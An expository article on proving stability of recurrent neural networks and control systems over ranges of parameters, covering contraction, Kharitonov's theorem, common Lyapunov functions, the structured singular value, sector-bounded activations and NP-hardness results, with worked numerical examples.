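# Certifying the stability of neural networks over ranges of parameters

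## What a stability guarantee over a parameter range says

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback, in which an instrument measures what a machine is doing and a controller uses the measurement to correct it. Autopilots, power grids and chemical reactors all use feedback. The basic requirement is stability, which means roughly that a disturbance dies out or at least stays small. But engineers rarely know the system exactly. An aircraft loses weight as it burns fuel, friction changes with wear, and a resistor matches its label only to within a few per cent. Control theorists therefore look for proofs of stability that hold for every parameter value in a stated range.

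Neural networks pose the same problem on a larger scale. They pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network may have millions of weights, and further training changes them. If the network controls a machine, some of the machine's constants are uncertain too. Simulation cannot test every setting, because an interval contains infinitely many.

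### The form of the claim

A guarantee over a range of parameters has this form:

> For every parameter value p in the set P, and every admissible input, the system has property S.

"The system" is usually a rule that produces the next state from the current one, $x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), p)$. The state $x(t)$ is the list of numbers the system carries from one time step to the next, $u(t)$ is the external input, and $p$ is the list of parameters. P is the parameter set, most often a box with one interval per parameter. The admissible inputs are the signals for which the guarantee must hold, for example all signals or only those that never exceed 1 in size. Property S is one of several precise definitions of stability.

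A single parameter value and input that together make the network unstable are enough to refute a claim of stability over a range, but no number of successful simulations can prove it. A certificate is a mathematical object or bound that anyone can check and that proves stability for all the parameter values and inputs at once. Failing to find a certificate is less conclusive than finding one, because most practical tests are conservative, meaning that they never certify an unstable system but reject some stable ones.

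The letter p can stand for the network's weights or for the constants of the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, distinguish the weights computed in training from the plant. The designer chooses the weights and knows them exactly, but can measure plant constants, such as the friction in a joint or the rate of a chemical reaction, only to within a tolerance. A guarantee over a box of weights therefore permits retraining or rounding inside the box, while a guarantee over a range of plant constants allows for uncertainty about the plant. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, a network that is stable by itself for every weight in its box can still destabilize a robot arm that carries a heavier load than expected.

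### The properties and their formulas

In the formulas below, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary length of a vector.

- Lyapunov stability is a property of an equilibrium $\bar{x}$, a state that the undisturbed system never leaves, and it means that trajectories starting close enough to $\bar{x}$ stay close: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\lVert x(0)-\bar{x}\rVert < \delta$ implies $\lVert x(t)-\bar{x}\rVert < \varepsilon$ for all $t$.
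- Contraction means that any two trajectories under the same input approach each other at a guaranteed rate: $\lVert x^a(t)-x^b(t)\rVert \le K\alpha^t \lVert x^a(0)-x^b(0)\rVert$, with $K > 0$ and $0 \le \alpha < 1$.
- Input-to-state stability (ISS) means that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and that the effect of the initial state dies out: $\lVert x(t)\rVert \le \beta(\lVert x(0)\rVert, t) + \gamma(\max\lVert u\rVert)$, where $\beta$ shrinks to zero over time and $\gamma$ rises from zero with the size of the input.
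- The Lipschitz constant of a function $\Phi$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, that is, the smallest $L$ with $\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\rVert \le L\lVert x-y\rVert$ for all $x$ and $y$.
- The gain of a system that starts from rest is the largest ratio of output size to input size over whole signals, that is, the smallest $g$ with $\sum_t \lVert y(t)\rVert^2 \le g^2 \sum_t \lVert u(t)\rVert^2$.

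The usual way to prove convergence to an equilibrium is to find a Lyapunov function, a positive function V of the state that decreases along every trajectory. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) gives the condition for an equilibrium at zero as $V(x) - V(f(x)) \ge \varepsilon\lVert x\rVert^2$ for all x. Summing this inequality along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves $\sum_t \lVert x(t)\rVert^2 \le V(x(0))/\varepsilon$. The sum is finite, so the state must go to zero. Checking one inequality over all states therefore proves convergence without computing any trajectories.

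For linear systems, convergence to the equilibrium and contraction are equivalent, because the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the undisturbed system. This equivalence need not hold for nonlinear systems. Manchester and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with S-shaped activation functions always has a bounded state, because these functions map every number into a fixed interval. Its behaviour within that interval can still be chaotic, with neighbouring trajectories moving rapidly apart.

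### Networks with and without time

A feedforward network passes numbers from the first layer to the last and stores nothing between inputs. A recurrent network has internal loops, so it has a state. Lyapunov stability, contraction and input-to-state stability (ISS) are properties of state trajectories, which a feedforward network on its own does not have.

*Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) uses the Lipschitz constant L to guarantee that small changes to the input don't alter the label a classifier chooses. A classifier is a network that gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin m, no change to the input shorter than m/(2L) can alter the label. With a margin of 1 and L = 10, that length is 0.05. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is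 fast on every network, and in practice people use upper bounds. The simplest bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers together and is often far too large. Layer-by-layer bounds can also cover a whole box of weights.

A feedforward network and a plant form a loop with a state when the network's output acts on the plant and the plant's response becomes the network's next input. The other properties apply to that loop.

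Authors use "stability" for all of these properties and others, so a network that is stable by one paper's definition may well fail another's. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) treats the layers of a feedforward network as steps in time and uses the word for Lipschitz continuity from the first layer to the last. Ehrhardt and colleagues also use it for networks that train reliably because the training signal does not fade as it passes back through the layers. Their construction keeps the norm of each layer's derivative at 1 or above, so no layer can be a contraction.

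### A single neuron

The smallest useful example is one unit that feeds its output back to itself:

$$x(t+1) = \tanh(w\,x(t) + u(t)).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and 1. Its slope never exceeds 1. Two trajectories under the same input therefore satisfy

$$|x^a(t+1) - x^b(t+1)| \le |w x^a(t) + u(t) - w x^b(t) - u(t)| = |w|\,|x^a(t) - x^b(t)|.$$

The input cancels. If |w| < 1, the neuron is contracting at rate |w|, whatever the input.

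When w ranges over [0.5, 0.9], every member contracts at least as fast as the one with w = 0.9, so the certificate for the whole range is that member's bound, $0.9^t$. At w = 0.5, any difference between two starting states falls below one per cent of its original size within 7 steps, but the certificate guarantees this only after 44. The worst member also sets the gain bound for the range, because 1/(1 − |w|) is 2 at w = 0.5 and 10 at w = 0.9.

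At w = 1.2 with zero input, the equation for the resting states, x = tanh(1.2x), has three solutions, at 0 and near ±0.659. The slope of the update is 1.2 at 0, so small deviations grow. It is about 0.68 at ±0.659, so nearby states converge to those points. A start at 0.01 ends near 0.659, and a start at −0.01 ends near −0.659. The effect of the starting state never fades, which rules out both contraction and ISS, even though the state stays between −1 and 1. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) derives the same behavior for a slightly more general cell, which has one stable state for feedback weights up to 1 and two for larger weights when the input is near zero.

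No proof can certify the range [0.5, 1.2], because the claim is false for every w above 1. A less conservative test could not certify it either.

The guarantee depends on which inputs are admissible. At w = 1.2, the two stable states coexist only under constant inputs smaller than about 0.056. Under a constant input of 0.1, there is a single resting state, and every starting state leads to it. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (Gallicchio, 2018) reports a similar effect in larger tanh networks. Gallicchio drove networks of 100 units with a laser recording and with sunspot counts, restarted each from 50 random states, and measured how far the trajectories stayed from one that started at zero. The starting state stopped mattering in many networks well outside the known stability conditions, and larger inputs helped. These results are useful to someone who will only feed in signals like these,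 but they cover just two signals, and a guarantee for every admissible input needs a proof.

### Operator norm and spectral radius

With many units, a matrix W takes the place of the number w, and |w| splits into two quantities. The operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector in one step. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W, and it gives the long-run growth rate per step. A linear system x(t+1) = Wx(t) is stable exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. The two can differ a great deal:

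$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. The operator norm is about 5.16. A disturbance (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) after one step, about five times as long, and peaks at about 19 times its original size after nine or ten steps. It does not drop below its original size until step 55. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) analyses the same effect in continuous-time linear networks, where a stable network can temporarily amplify disturbances unless its connection matrix is symmetric or it has only one dimension.

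The constant K in the definition of contraction allows the distance to grow temporarily before it shrinks, so this linear system counts as contracting under the definition Manchester and colleagues use. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) requires every step to shrink the distance, and by that definition the same system is not stable. The difference matters for a machine that breaks at ten times its normal load, because a certificate based on the first definition can still allow a temporary rise to that level.

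The operator norm gives a safe test for nonlinear networks. If ‖W‖ times the steepest slope of the activation function is below 1, the argument for the single neuron still applies. In *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025) give the resulting limits as ‖W‖ < 1 for tanh and ‖W‖ < 4 for the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Practitioners often scale the spectral radius below 1 instead. Gallicchio notes that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the starting state to lose its influence when the input is nonzero.

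The norm test is conservative. A tanh network with the weight matrix above fails it by a factor of five, even though the network is contracting, because the second unit contracts at rate 0.9 and feeds the first, which also contracts at rate 0.9. Measuring distance differently fixes this. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) requires only that the update be a contraction "in some metric". If the second coordinate is multiplied by 100 when measuring distance, the entry 5 becomes 0.05, the norm drops to about 0.93, and the network passes.

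### Point, region and class guarantees

A point guarantee holds for one weight setting, such as w = 0.7, so the next training step can void it. A region guarantee holds for every setting in a stated region, such as the interval [0.5, 0.9]. It still applies during training as long as the weights stay in that region, which has to be checked. A class guarantee holds for every setting that the parameterization can produce. For the neuron, one can write w = 0.9 tanh(v) and train v instead of w. Then |w| stays below 0.9 for every v, so no check is needed. However, this parameterization excludes some stable neurons, such as one with w = 0.95.

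Miller and Hardt work with a convex set of weights, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members, and assume that every model in it is stable. For tanh networks, they enforce this by bringing the norm of the recurrent weight matrix W back below 1 after each training step. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) constructs a convex set of contracting networks that includes Miller and Hardt's set as a special case.

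Several point guarantees do not add up to a region guarantee, not even for the values between two certified points. Manchester and colleagues give a pair of matrices that shows this:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A and B each have spectral radius 0.5, so both are stable, but their average has spectral radius 1.25 and is unstable. Checking only the two ends of a range can therefore miss a failure in the middle. A system that applies A and B in turn can also grow fourfold every two steps, so a guarantee has to state whether the parameter stays fixed or may change during the run. Bounding the operator norm avoids both problems. If two matrices have norm at most 0.9, so does every matrix on the line between them, and any sequence of such matrices shrinks distances at every step. This is a good reason to use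 a norm test for a range of parameters, even though the test is conservative.

### Stable does not mean correct

The guarantees describe how the effects of disturbances and starting states die out, not whether the network's outputs are correct. A network that always outputs zero, for example, is useless but stable in every sense defined above.

Stability can even prevent a model from giving right answers when they depend on long-term memory. Miller and Hardt prove that if a model contracts at every step, its state depends, up to any chosen error, only on a limited number of recent inputs. For the neuron at w = 0.9, with inputs no larger than 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, their bound is 66 steps. A contraction certificate excludes the bistable cell, whose feedback weight can rise above 1 so that the cell can hold a value for longer.

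How much the stability constraint worsens performance depends on the task. Miller and Hardt trained recurrent networks with and without it. The results were the same for predicting piano notes in Bach chorales. They measured next-word prediction on Wikipedia text by perplexity (the model's uncertainty, where lower is better). The constraint worsened the perplexity of an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, from 95.7 to 113.2, but slightly improved that of a plain recurrent network, from 146.7 to 143.5. The LSTM gap may overstate the constraint's effect, since they tuned the training settings for the unconstrained models and reused them for the stable ones.

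## How control theory certifies a range of parameters

The classical guarantees concern linear systems in continuous time, where the state changes smoothly rather than in steps. The state obeys $\dot{x} = Ax$, and every disturbance consists of terms that grow or shrink like $e^{\lambda t}$, where λ is an eigenvalue of A. The system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalues are the roots of A's characteristic polynomial, and the best-known theorem about a parameter range is about polynomials.

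### Kharitonov's theorem

An engineer who knows each coefficient of a polynomial only to within an interval faces infinitely many polynomials. Faedo asked in 1953 what makes all of them stable, as Stefan, Welters and Elsinger recount in *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop* (2025), and Vladimir Kharitonov answered in 1978. It is enough to test four of them. If $a_i^-$ and $a_i^+$ are the lower and upper limits of coefficient $a_i$, the four are

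$$\begin{aligned} k_1 &= a_0^- + a_1^- s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + \cdots \\ k_2 &= a_0^+ + a_1^- s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + \cdots \\ k_3 &= a_0^+ + a_1^+ s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + \cdots \\ k_4 &= a_0^- + a_1^+ s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + \cdots \end{aligned}$$

and the pattern repeats every four coefficients. The whole family is stable if and only if these four are. The number stays at four for any degree, although a box of eleven coefficients already has 2,048 corners.

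Take the cubic $s^3 + a_2s^2 + a_1s + a_0$ with $a_2$ in [2, 3], $a_1$ in [4, 6] and $a_0$ in [1, 7]. A cubic of this form is stable exactly when its coefficients are positive and $a_2a_1 > a_0$.

| Polynomial | $a_2a_1$ | $a_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = s^3+3s^2+4s+1$ | 12 | 1 |
| $k_2 = s^3+2s^2+4s+7$ | 8 | 7 |
| $k_3 = s^3+2s^2+6s+7$ | 12 | 7 |
| $k_4 = s^3+3s^2+6s+1$ | 18 | 1 |

All four pass, so every cubic in the box is stable. The polynomial $k_2$ comes closest to failing, since 2·4 = 8 only just exceeds 7. If $a_0$ could reach 8, $k_2$ would factor into $(s+2)(s^2+4)$, whose roots ±2i give an oscillation that never dies out. If $a_0$ could reach 9, the oscillation would grow, and the family would not be stable.

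The proof uses the fact that roots move continuously with the coefficients. If one member of the family is stable and another is not, a root must sit on the imaginary axis somewhere between them, at s = iω. There the even powers of s are real and the odd powers imaginary:

$$p(i\omega) = (a_0 - a_2\omega^2 + a_4\omega^4 - \cdots) + i\,(a_1\omega - a_3\omega^3 + \cdots).$$

The two brackets share no coefficients, so they vary independently, and for each ω the values p(iω) fill a rectangle whose corners are the values of the four Kharitonov polynomials. An unstable member can exist only if this rectangle touches zero at some ω. The rectangle starts away from zero at ω = 0 and could reach it only through an edge. The ends of each edge are values of stable polynomials, which turn counterclockwise around zero as ω rises. An edge with zero between its ends would therefore have to tilt, which is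 impossible because the edges stay parallel to the axes.

Kharitonov's original theorem assumes that the leading coefficient cannot be zero. Mori and Kokame removed that assumption in 1992, but their test needed two extra polynomials. Hernandez and Dormido showed in 1996 that the original four suffice. Stefan and colleagues give a short proof that allows the leading coefficient to be zero. Their example is a family of quartics whose leading coefficient lies in [0, 1], so the family includes cubics where that coefficient is zero.

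A more serious restriction is that the coefficients must vary independently. A physical constant such as a mass usually enters several coefficients at once. The theorem can still be applied by giving each coefficient its own interval, but this enlarged family contains polynomials that the real system never has. Suppose that $a_0$ in the cubic runs from 1 to 9 and that $a_1 = 4 + (a_0-1)/4$. Then $a_1$ still runs from 4 to 6, and the test fails because the enlarged family includes the polynomial with $a_0 = 9$ and $a_1 = 4$. In the real family $a_0 = 9$ always comes with $a_1 = 6$, and $a_2a_1 - a_0$ never drops below 3, so the system is stable over the whole range.

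An exact test exists when the polynomial's coefficients depend affinely on the parameters, meaning that each coefficient is a constant plus fixed multiples of the parameters. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) describes the edge theorem of Bartlett, Hollot and Huang, which shows that it is enough to check the edges of the family, where one parameter varies and each of the others is fixed at one end of its range. With m parameters there are $m2^{m-1}$ edges, or 5,120 for ten parameters. A later method by Sideris avoids checking them all and needs a number of operations proportional to $m^3n^2$ for polynomials of degree n.

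Kharitonov's argument also depends on continuous time, but most recurrent networks run in discrete time. In discrete time, the boundary of stability is the unit circle instead of the imaginary axis. Powers of a number on the circle need not be purely real or purely imaginary, so the polynomial's possible values need not form a rectangle, and the proof fails.

### Why testing the end points fails for matrices

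The weights of a network come as matrices, and the pair from Manchester and colleagues has already shown that the average of two stable matrices can be unstable. A family with a single parameter shows how much of a range such a failure can cover:

$$A(s) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4(1-s) \\ 4s & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Both eigenvalues are −1 at s = 0 and s = 1. In between, they are $-1 \pm 4\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. The larger one is +1 at s = 0.5 and is positive whenever s lies between about 0.067 and 0.933, so 87 per cent of the range is unstable.

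Each entry of A(s) is linear in s, but the determinant, 1 − 16s(1−s), is quadratic because it contains the product of two entries. At s = 0 the first unit has no influence on the second, and at s = 1 the second has none on the first. They form a feedback loop only when s is between 0 and 1.

An interval matrix is a box of matrices in which each entry varies independently over its own interval. For 2-by-2 matrices, testing the corners of the box is enough, because stability depends only on the trace and the determinant. Both are affine in each single entry, so their extremes lie at corners. For larger matrices, the stability condition contains squares of the diagonal entries, and a square can have its extreme inside an interval. Bialas published a theorem that the corners suffice for matrices of any size, but Wang, Wang and Yu put the word "proved" in quotation marks when they cite it in *Stability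 of Polytopic Polynomial Matrices*. According to Blondel and Tsitsiklis, even the stability of all the edges does not guarantee that the whole interval matrix is stable, and no result like Kharitonov's exists for such families.

### One Lyapunov function for the whole box

Eigenvalues are awkward because they depend on the matrix in a complicated way. Control theorists get round this by looking for a quadratic Lyapunov function, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where P is a positive definite matrix (one for which V is positive at every nonzero x). Along a trajectory of $\dot{x} = Ax$, V changes at the rate $x^\top(A^\top P + PA)x$. If

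$$A^\top P + PA \prec 0,$$

where the symbol ≺ 0 means that the matrix is negative definite, V always falls and the system is stable. With A given, this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in P, a condition that convex optimization can solve.

Let A depend affinely on the parameters, $A(p) = A_0 + p_1A_1 + \cdots + p_mA_m$, with p in a box. Every p in the box is a weighted average of the corners, so A(p) is the same weighted average of the corner matrices. For a fixed P, the left side of the inequality is linear in A, and a weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite. So if one P satisfies the inequality at all the corners, it satisfies it everywhere in the box. This result does not apply to the previous example, where both end points are stable but no single P works for both.

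The corner test also works in discrete time, where the condition is $P - A^\top P A \succ 0$. The term $A^\top P A$ is convex in $A$, so its value at an average of the corners never exceeds the average of its values at the corners.

A unit mass on a spring shows what the test can do. With damping 1 and stiffness k, the position y obeys $\ddot{y} + \dot{y} + ky = 0$. Write v for the velocity and try

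$$V = 2y^2 + yv + v^2, \qquad \dot{V} = -ky^2 + (3-2k)yv - v^2.$$

This rate is negative for every nonzero state when $(3-2k)^2 < 4k$. The condition is 1 < 4 at k = 1 and 9 < 12 at k = 3, so it holds at both. These two checks certify every stiffness from 1 to 3.

Choosing a different quadratic V cannot extend the range much further. Replacing the 2 in V with another number p changes the condition to $(2p-1-2k)^2 < 4k$, and no single p satisfies this for every k in a range that starts at 1 and reaches 4. Other quadratic functions do no better. Yet the mass comes to rest for every fixed positive stiffness, so the test is conservative when the stiffness is fixed, because it fails on ranges where every value is stable.

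The number of corners is $2^m$, which is manageable for ten parameters but not for a million. Boyd and Balakrishnan report in *Control System Analysis and Synthesis via Linear Matrix Inequalities* that solving a set of simultaneous Lyapunov inequalities takes about as long as solving the same number of ordinary Lyapunov equations, which are linear and quick to solve. The method can also design a controller. In *Lecture 13*, Peet treats a controller that feeds back the state through a matrix K. The product KP would make the inequality nonlinear in the unknowns, so he replaces it with a new unknown Z, solves the LMIs at the corners, and recovers $K = ZP^{-1}$. The resulting K keeps the eigenvalues in a chosen region for the whole parameter set.

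To reduce the conservatism, one can let the Lyapunov function depend on the parameter. For the spring, replace the constant 2 by k + ½:

$$V = (k+\tfrac12)y^2 + yv + v^2, \qquad \dot{V} = -ky^2 - v^2.$$

The cross term vanishes, and this one formula certifies every fixed stiffness above zero. Gahinet, Apkarian and Chilali (1996), in *Affine parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions and real parametric uncertainty*, let P depend affinely on several parameters and search for it with LMIs, "admittedly with some conservatism". The conservatism arises because the product of P(p) and A(p) generally contains squares and cross-products of the parameters, so the corner argument needs additional conditions. In the spring example, the square happens to cancel. Chesi, a control theorist at the University of Hong Kong, lists further variants in which P is a polynomial in the parameters. For a single parameter,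 a polynomial of high enough degree always succeeds if the family is stable, but each added degree brings more unknowns to solve for.

### Parameters that move

Alternating the two stable matrices from Manchester and colleagues can make the state grow fourfold every two steps. This still happens when their diagonal entries are zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

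All the eigenvalues are now zero, and either matrix alone turns any state into zero within two steps. When the two alternate, each matrix doubles the signal and moves it to the position where the other acts on it.

The spring can fail in the same way, even though it is stable at every fixed stiffness between 1 and 9. Suppose the stiffness is 1 while the mass moves away from the centre and 9 while it comes back. The mass travels far against the soft spring, and the stiff spring then pulls it back hard. Each trip out and back takes about 1.8 time units, and the mass passes the centre 22 per cent faster than the time before, despite the damping.

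The common Lyapunov test therefore correctly rejects this range if the stiffness can jump. A common Lyapunov function V decreases at every instant whatever the current value of p, so it certifies stability even when p varies arbitrarily fast. Some of the test's apparent conservatism comes from this stronger guarantee, but some is real, because the quadratic test stops certifying stability at an upper stiffness of 4, while this back-and-forth schedule produces growth only above about 6.7.

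Peet remarks in his lecture that for time-varying uncertainty "eigenvalues are meaningless". The joint spectral radius replaces the spectral radius in this case. It is the fastest growth per step that any sequence of the allowed matrices can produce. For the two matrices above it is 2, although each has spectral radius 0. Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe procedures that approximate it to any desired accuracy but may never finish when its value is exactly 1. No algorithm can decide in general whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, even for two matrices.

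Engineers handle changing parameters with gain scheduling, where a controller adjusts its settings according to a measured quantity such as airspeed or altitude. A designer may tune the controller at several fixed operating conditions and interpolate between them. This guarantees stability at each of those conditions, but not as the system moves from one to the next. A common Lyapunov function would cover these transitions, but it would also have to guarantee stability under physically impossible changes, such as an aircraft changing altitude instantly.

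A bound on the rate of change lies between these two extremes. When k moves, the parameter-dependent function for the spring picks up one extra term:

$$\dot{V} = -(k - \dot{k})y^2 - v^2.$$

If k never drops below 1, V still falls as long as the stiffness rises by no more than, say, 0.9 per time unit, and the stiffness may fall at any speed. The schedule that drove the mass to ever higher speeds violates this bound when it jumps from 1 to 9. The definition in *Affine parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions and real parametric uncertainty* therefore gives each parameter two intervals, one for its value and one for its rate of change. In discrete time the parameter changes by a finite step, which takes P(p(t)) to P(p(t+1)), and *Affine parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions for LPV systems with affine dependence* corrects earlier claims that the continuous-time treatment carries over with little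 change.

The same distinction applies to a network's weights. A network that learns while it controls a machine needs the stronger kind of certificate because its weights change during a run, unlike those of a network that is only retrained between runs, such as overnight.

### The structured singular value

Lyapunov tests answer yes or no for a given box. The structured singular value, written μ, measures how large the uncertainty may become before something goes wrong. To compute it, engineers separate the system into two parts. A matrix Δ collects everything uncertain, in blocks along its diagonal with zeros elsewhere, and a matrix M holds everything known. The two form a loop, u = Mv and v = Δu. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define

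$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

where the minimum runs over all Δ with the prescribed blocks, and μ is 0 if no such Δ makes the determinant vanish. When the determinant is zero, the loop equations have nonzero solutions of any size, which Packard and Doyle interpret as instability. If μ(M) = 0.5, the smallest dangerous Δ has norm 2, and every smaller one is safe. For a system that evolves in time, M depends on the frequency, and the engineer checks μ at every frequency.

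The block structure decides what μ is. If Δ is a single complex number times the identity, μ is the spectral radius of M. If Δ is a full matrix with no prescribed zeros, μ is the operator norm. Every other structure lies in between:

$$\rho(M) \le \mu(M) \le \lVert M\rVert.$$

The allowed size of Δ depends heavily on its structure for the matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 5 in the corner, whose operator norm is 5.16 and whose spectral radius is 0.9. If Δ has two independent numbers δ₁ and δ₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the determinant is (1 − 0.9δ₁)(1 − 0.9δ₂), so μ is 0.9 and both numbers may be as large as 1.1. If Δ may be any matrix, one of norm 0.2 can make the determinant zero, and the loop is then no longer stable.

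Computing μ exactly is hard, so practitioners squeeze it between two bounds. The upper bound uses the same device that rescued this matrix from the norm test earlier, namely a change of scale. A positive definite matrix D that commutes with every Δ of the given structure can rescale M without changing μ, so $\lVert D^{1/2}MD^{-1/2}\rVert$ is an upper bound for every such D. It lies below β exactly when

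$$M^\top D M - \beta^2 D \prec 0,$$

which is an LMI in D (for complex M, the transpose becomes the conjugate transpose). In the example, weights heavier than the earlier factor of 100 bring the bound as close to 0.9 as one likes.

The lower bound comes from a search for a bad Δ. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, but any bad Δ it finds is a counterexample. If all perturbations up to norm 1 are allowed, an upper bound below 1 proves stability over the whole range, and a lower bound of 1 or more disproves it. Otherwise the bounds are inconclusive.

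The bounds above allow complex perturbations, which represent delays and unmodelled dynamics. Physical constants are real, so these bounds can be far too pessimistic for them. For example, let M be the quarter-turn rotation, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and let Δ be δ times the identity. The determinant of I − MΔ is 1 + δ². It is zero at δ = i, so complex μ is 1, but it is not zero for any real δ, so real μ is 0. Packard and Doyle, in *Quadratic Stability with Real and Complex Perturbations*, show that restricting perturbations to real values does not affect whether a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists when the uncertainty is a single unstructured norm-bounded block, but that the restriction matters when the uncertainty is structured.

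Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991), in *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*, use a second scaling matrix that exploits the parameters being real. The resulting upper bound is never worse than the one that treats the parameters as complex, and it is often much better. In their trials, the bounds were often accurate enough for engineering, but in a significant number of cases they were not. They expected practical algorithms for fewer than 100 real parameters. Real μ can also jump when the data change slightly, which makes it a doubtful measure of safety for an approximate model. Adding a little complex uncertainty to each parameter removes the jumps.

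Algorithms that search for counterexamples have since become very good. In a benchmark by ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, two of them were very accurate and used very little computation, one for purely real uncertainty and the other for complex or mixed uncertainty. Both compute lower bounds, so they can find a dangerous parameter value but cannot prove that none exists.

### Nonlinearities known only by their slope

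Everything so far concerns linear systems, and a neural network is not linear. The link is a problem that the Soviet engineer Anatoly Lur'e posed in the 1940s. A linear system has one nonlinear component in its feedback loop, for instance a valve or a motor that saturates. The engineer doesn't know its curve φ, only that it stays between two straight lines through the origin:

$$k_{\min}\,y^2 \le y\,\varphi(y) \le k_{\max}\,y^2.$$

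Absolute stability means that the loop is stable for every curve in this sector.

The spring example shows how to prove this. Replace the force ky by φ(y). At each moment φ(y)/y is between $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$, so the nonlinear spring behaves like a linear one whose stiffness varies within that range. The function $V = 2y^2 + yv + v^2$ decreases along every such motion when the stiffness stays between 1 and 3, so it proves stability for every nonlinear spring in that sector. For a single nonlinearity, engineers can get the same answer from a frequency plot, using the circle criterion. For this spring, it again gives the limit of 4.

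In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured that one could skip this work, and that if the loop is stable for every fixed linear gain in the range, it is stable for every curve in the sector. Later counterexamples refuted him. The conjecture does hold for this spring, by way of a Lyapunov function that depends on the curve. Putting the stored energy $\int\varphi(y)\,dy$ in place of $\tfrac12 ky^2$ in half the parameter-dependent function gives

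$$V = \tfrac12v^2 + \int_0^y \varphi(z)\,dz + \tfrac12yv + \tfrac14y^2, \qquad \dot{V} = -\tfrac12v^2 - \tfrac12\,y\,\varphi(y),$$

and the mass comes to rest even if the sector runs from 1 to 9. This works because the curve, unlike the switched stiffness, stays the same over time. It proves only that the undisturbed mass comes to rest. Two trajectories under the same input lie on different parts of the curve, and the effective stiffness between them changes as they move, so contraction does not follow.

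Activation functions fit this framework very well. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so for any two different numbers a and b the ratio (tanh a − tanh b)/(a − b) also lies between 0 and 1. If two trajectories of the recurrent network x(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t) + u(t)) receive the same input, their difference e obeys

$$e(t+1) = \Lambda(t)\,W\,e(t),$$

where Λ(t) is a diagonal matrix with one unknown number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The nonlinear network has become a linear system with as many moving parameters as neurons, and these parameters enter affinely.

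A network of n neurons would require $2^n$ corner checks with a general P. With a diagonal P one check is enough. If P = D is diagonal, it commutes with Λ, and Λ can only shrink vectors, so the single inequality

$$W^\top D W - D \prec 0$$

proves contraction for every input. This is the upper bound on μ with β = 1. For the matrix with 0.9 and 5 it holds with D = diag(1, 10⁴). The restriction to diagonal matrices loses some networks that a general P would certify, and treating Λ as arbitrary ignores that a particular neuron may never leave the steep part of its curve.

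### Where exact answers run out

The tests that scale are conservative, and complexity theory explains why nobody has found exact ones. Many exact stability tests are NP-hard, like computing a Lipschitz constant exactly, so no known method is fast on every instance. Blondel and Tsitsiklis show how early this begins with a proof that uses polynomials of degree one. Start from a logical puzzle with true-or-false variables $u_i$ and conditions such as "$u_1$ or $u_2$", and ask whether some assignment satisfies at least K of the conditions. This puzzle is NP-hard. Give each variable a parameter $a_i$ in [0, 1] and turn the condition "$u_1$ or $u_2$" into $a_1 + a_2 - a_1a_2$, which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. Add these terms over all conditions to get S(a), and consider the family

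$$x + K - S(a).$$

The polynomial's only root is S(a) − K. The sum S(a) is affine in each parameter separately, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where it equals the number of satisfied conditions. The family is stable exactly when no assignment satisfies K of them, so a fast stability test would solve the puzzle. Affine families have fast exact tests, so the difficulty arises once products of two parameters are allowed.

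In 1993, Poljak and Rohn, and independently Nemirovskii, showed that for interval matrices it is NP-hard to decide whether every matrix in the box is invertible or whether every one is stable. Deciding stability remains NP-hard even when only some entries of one row and one column vary, each between −1 and 1. It is also NP-hard to decide exactly whether every matrix in the box has operator norm below 1, which affects even the simplest test for a box of network weights.

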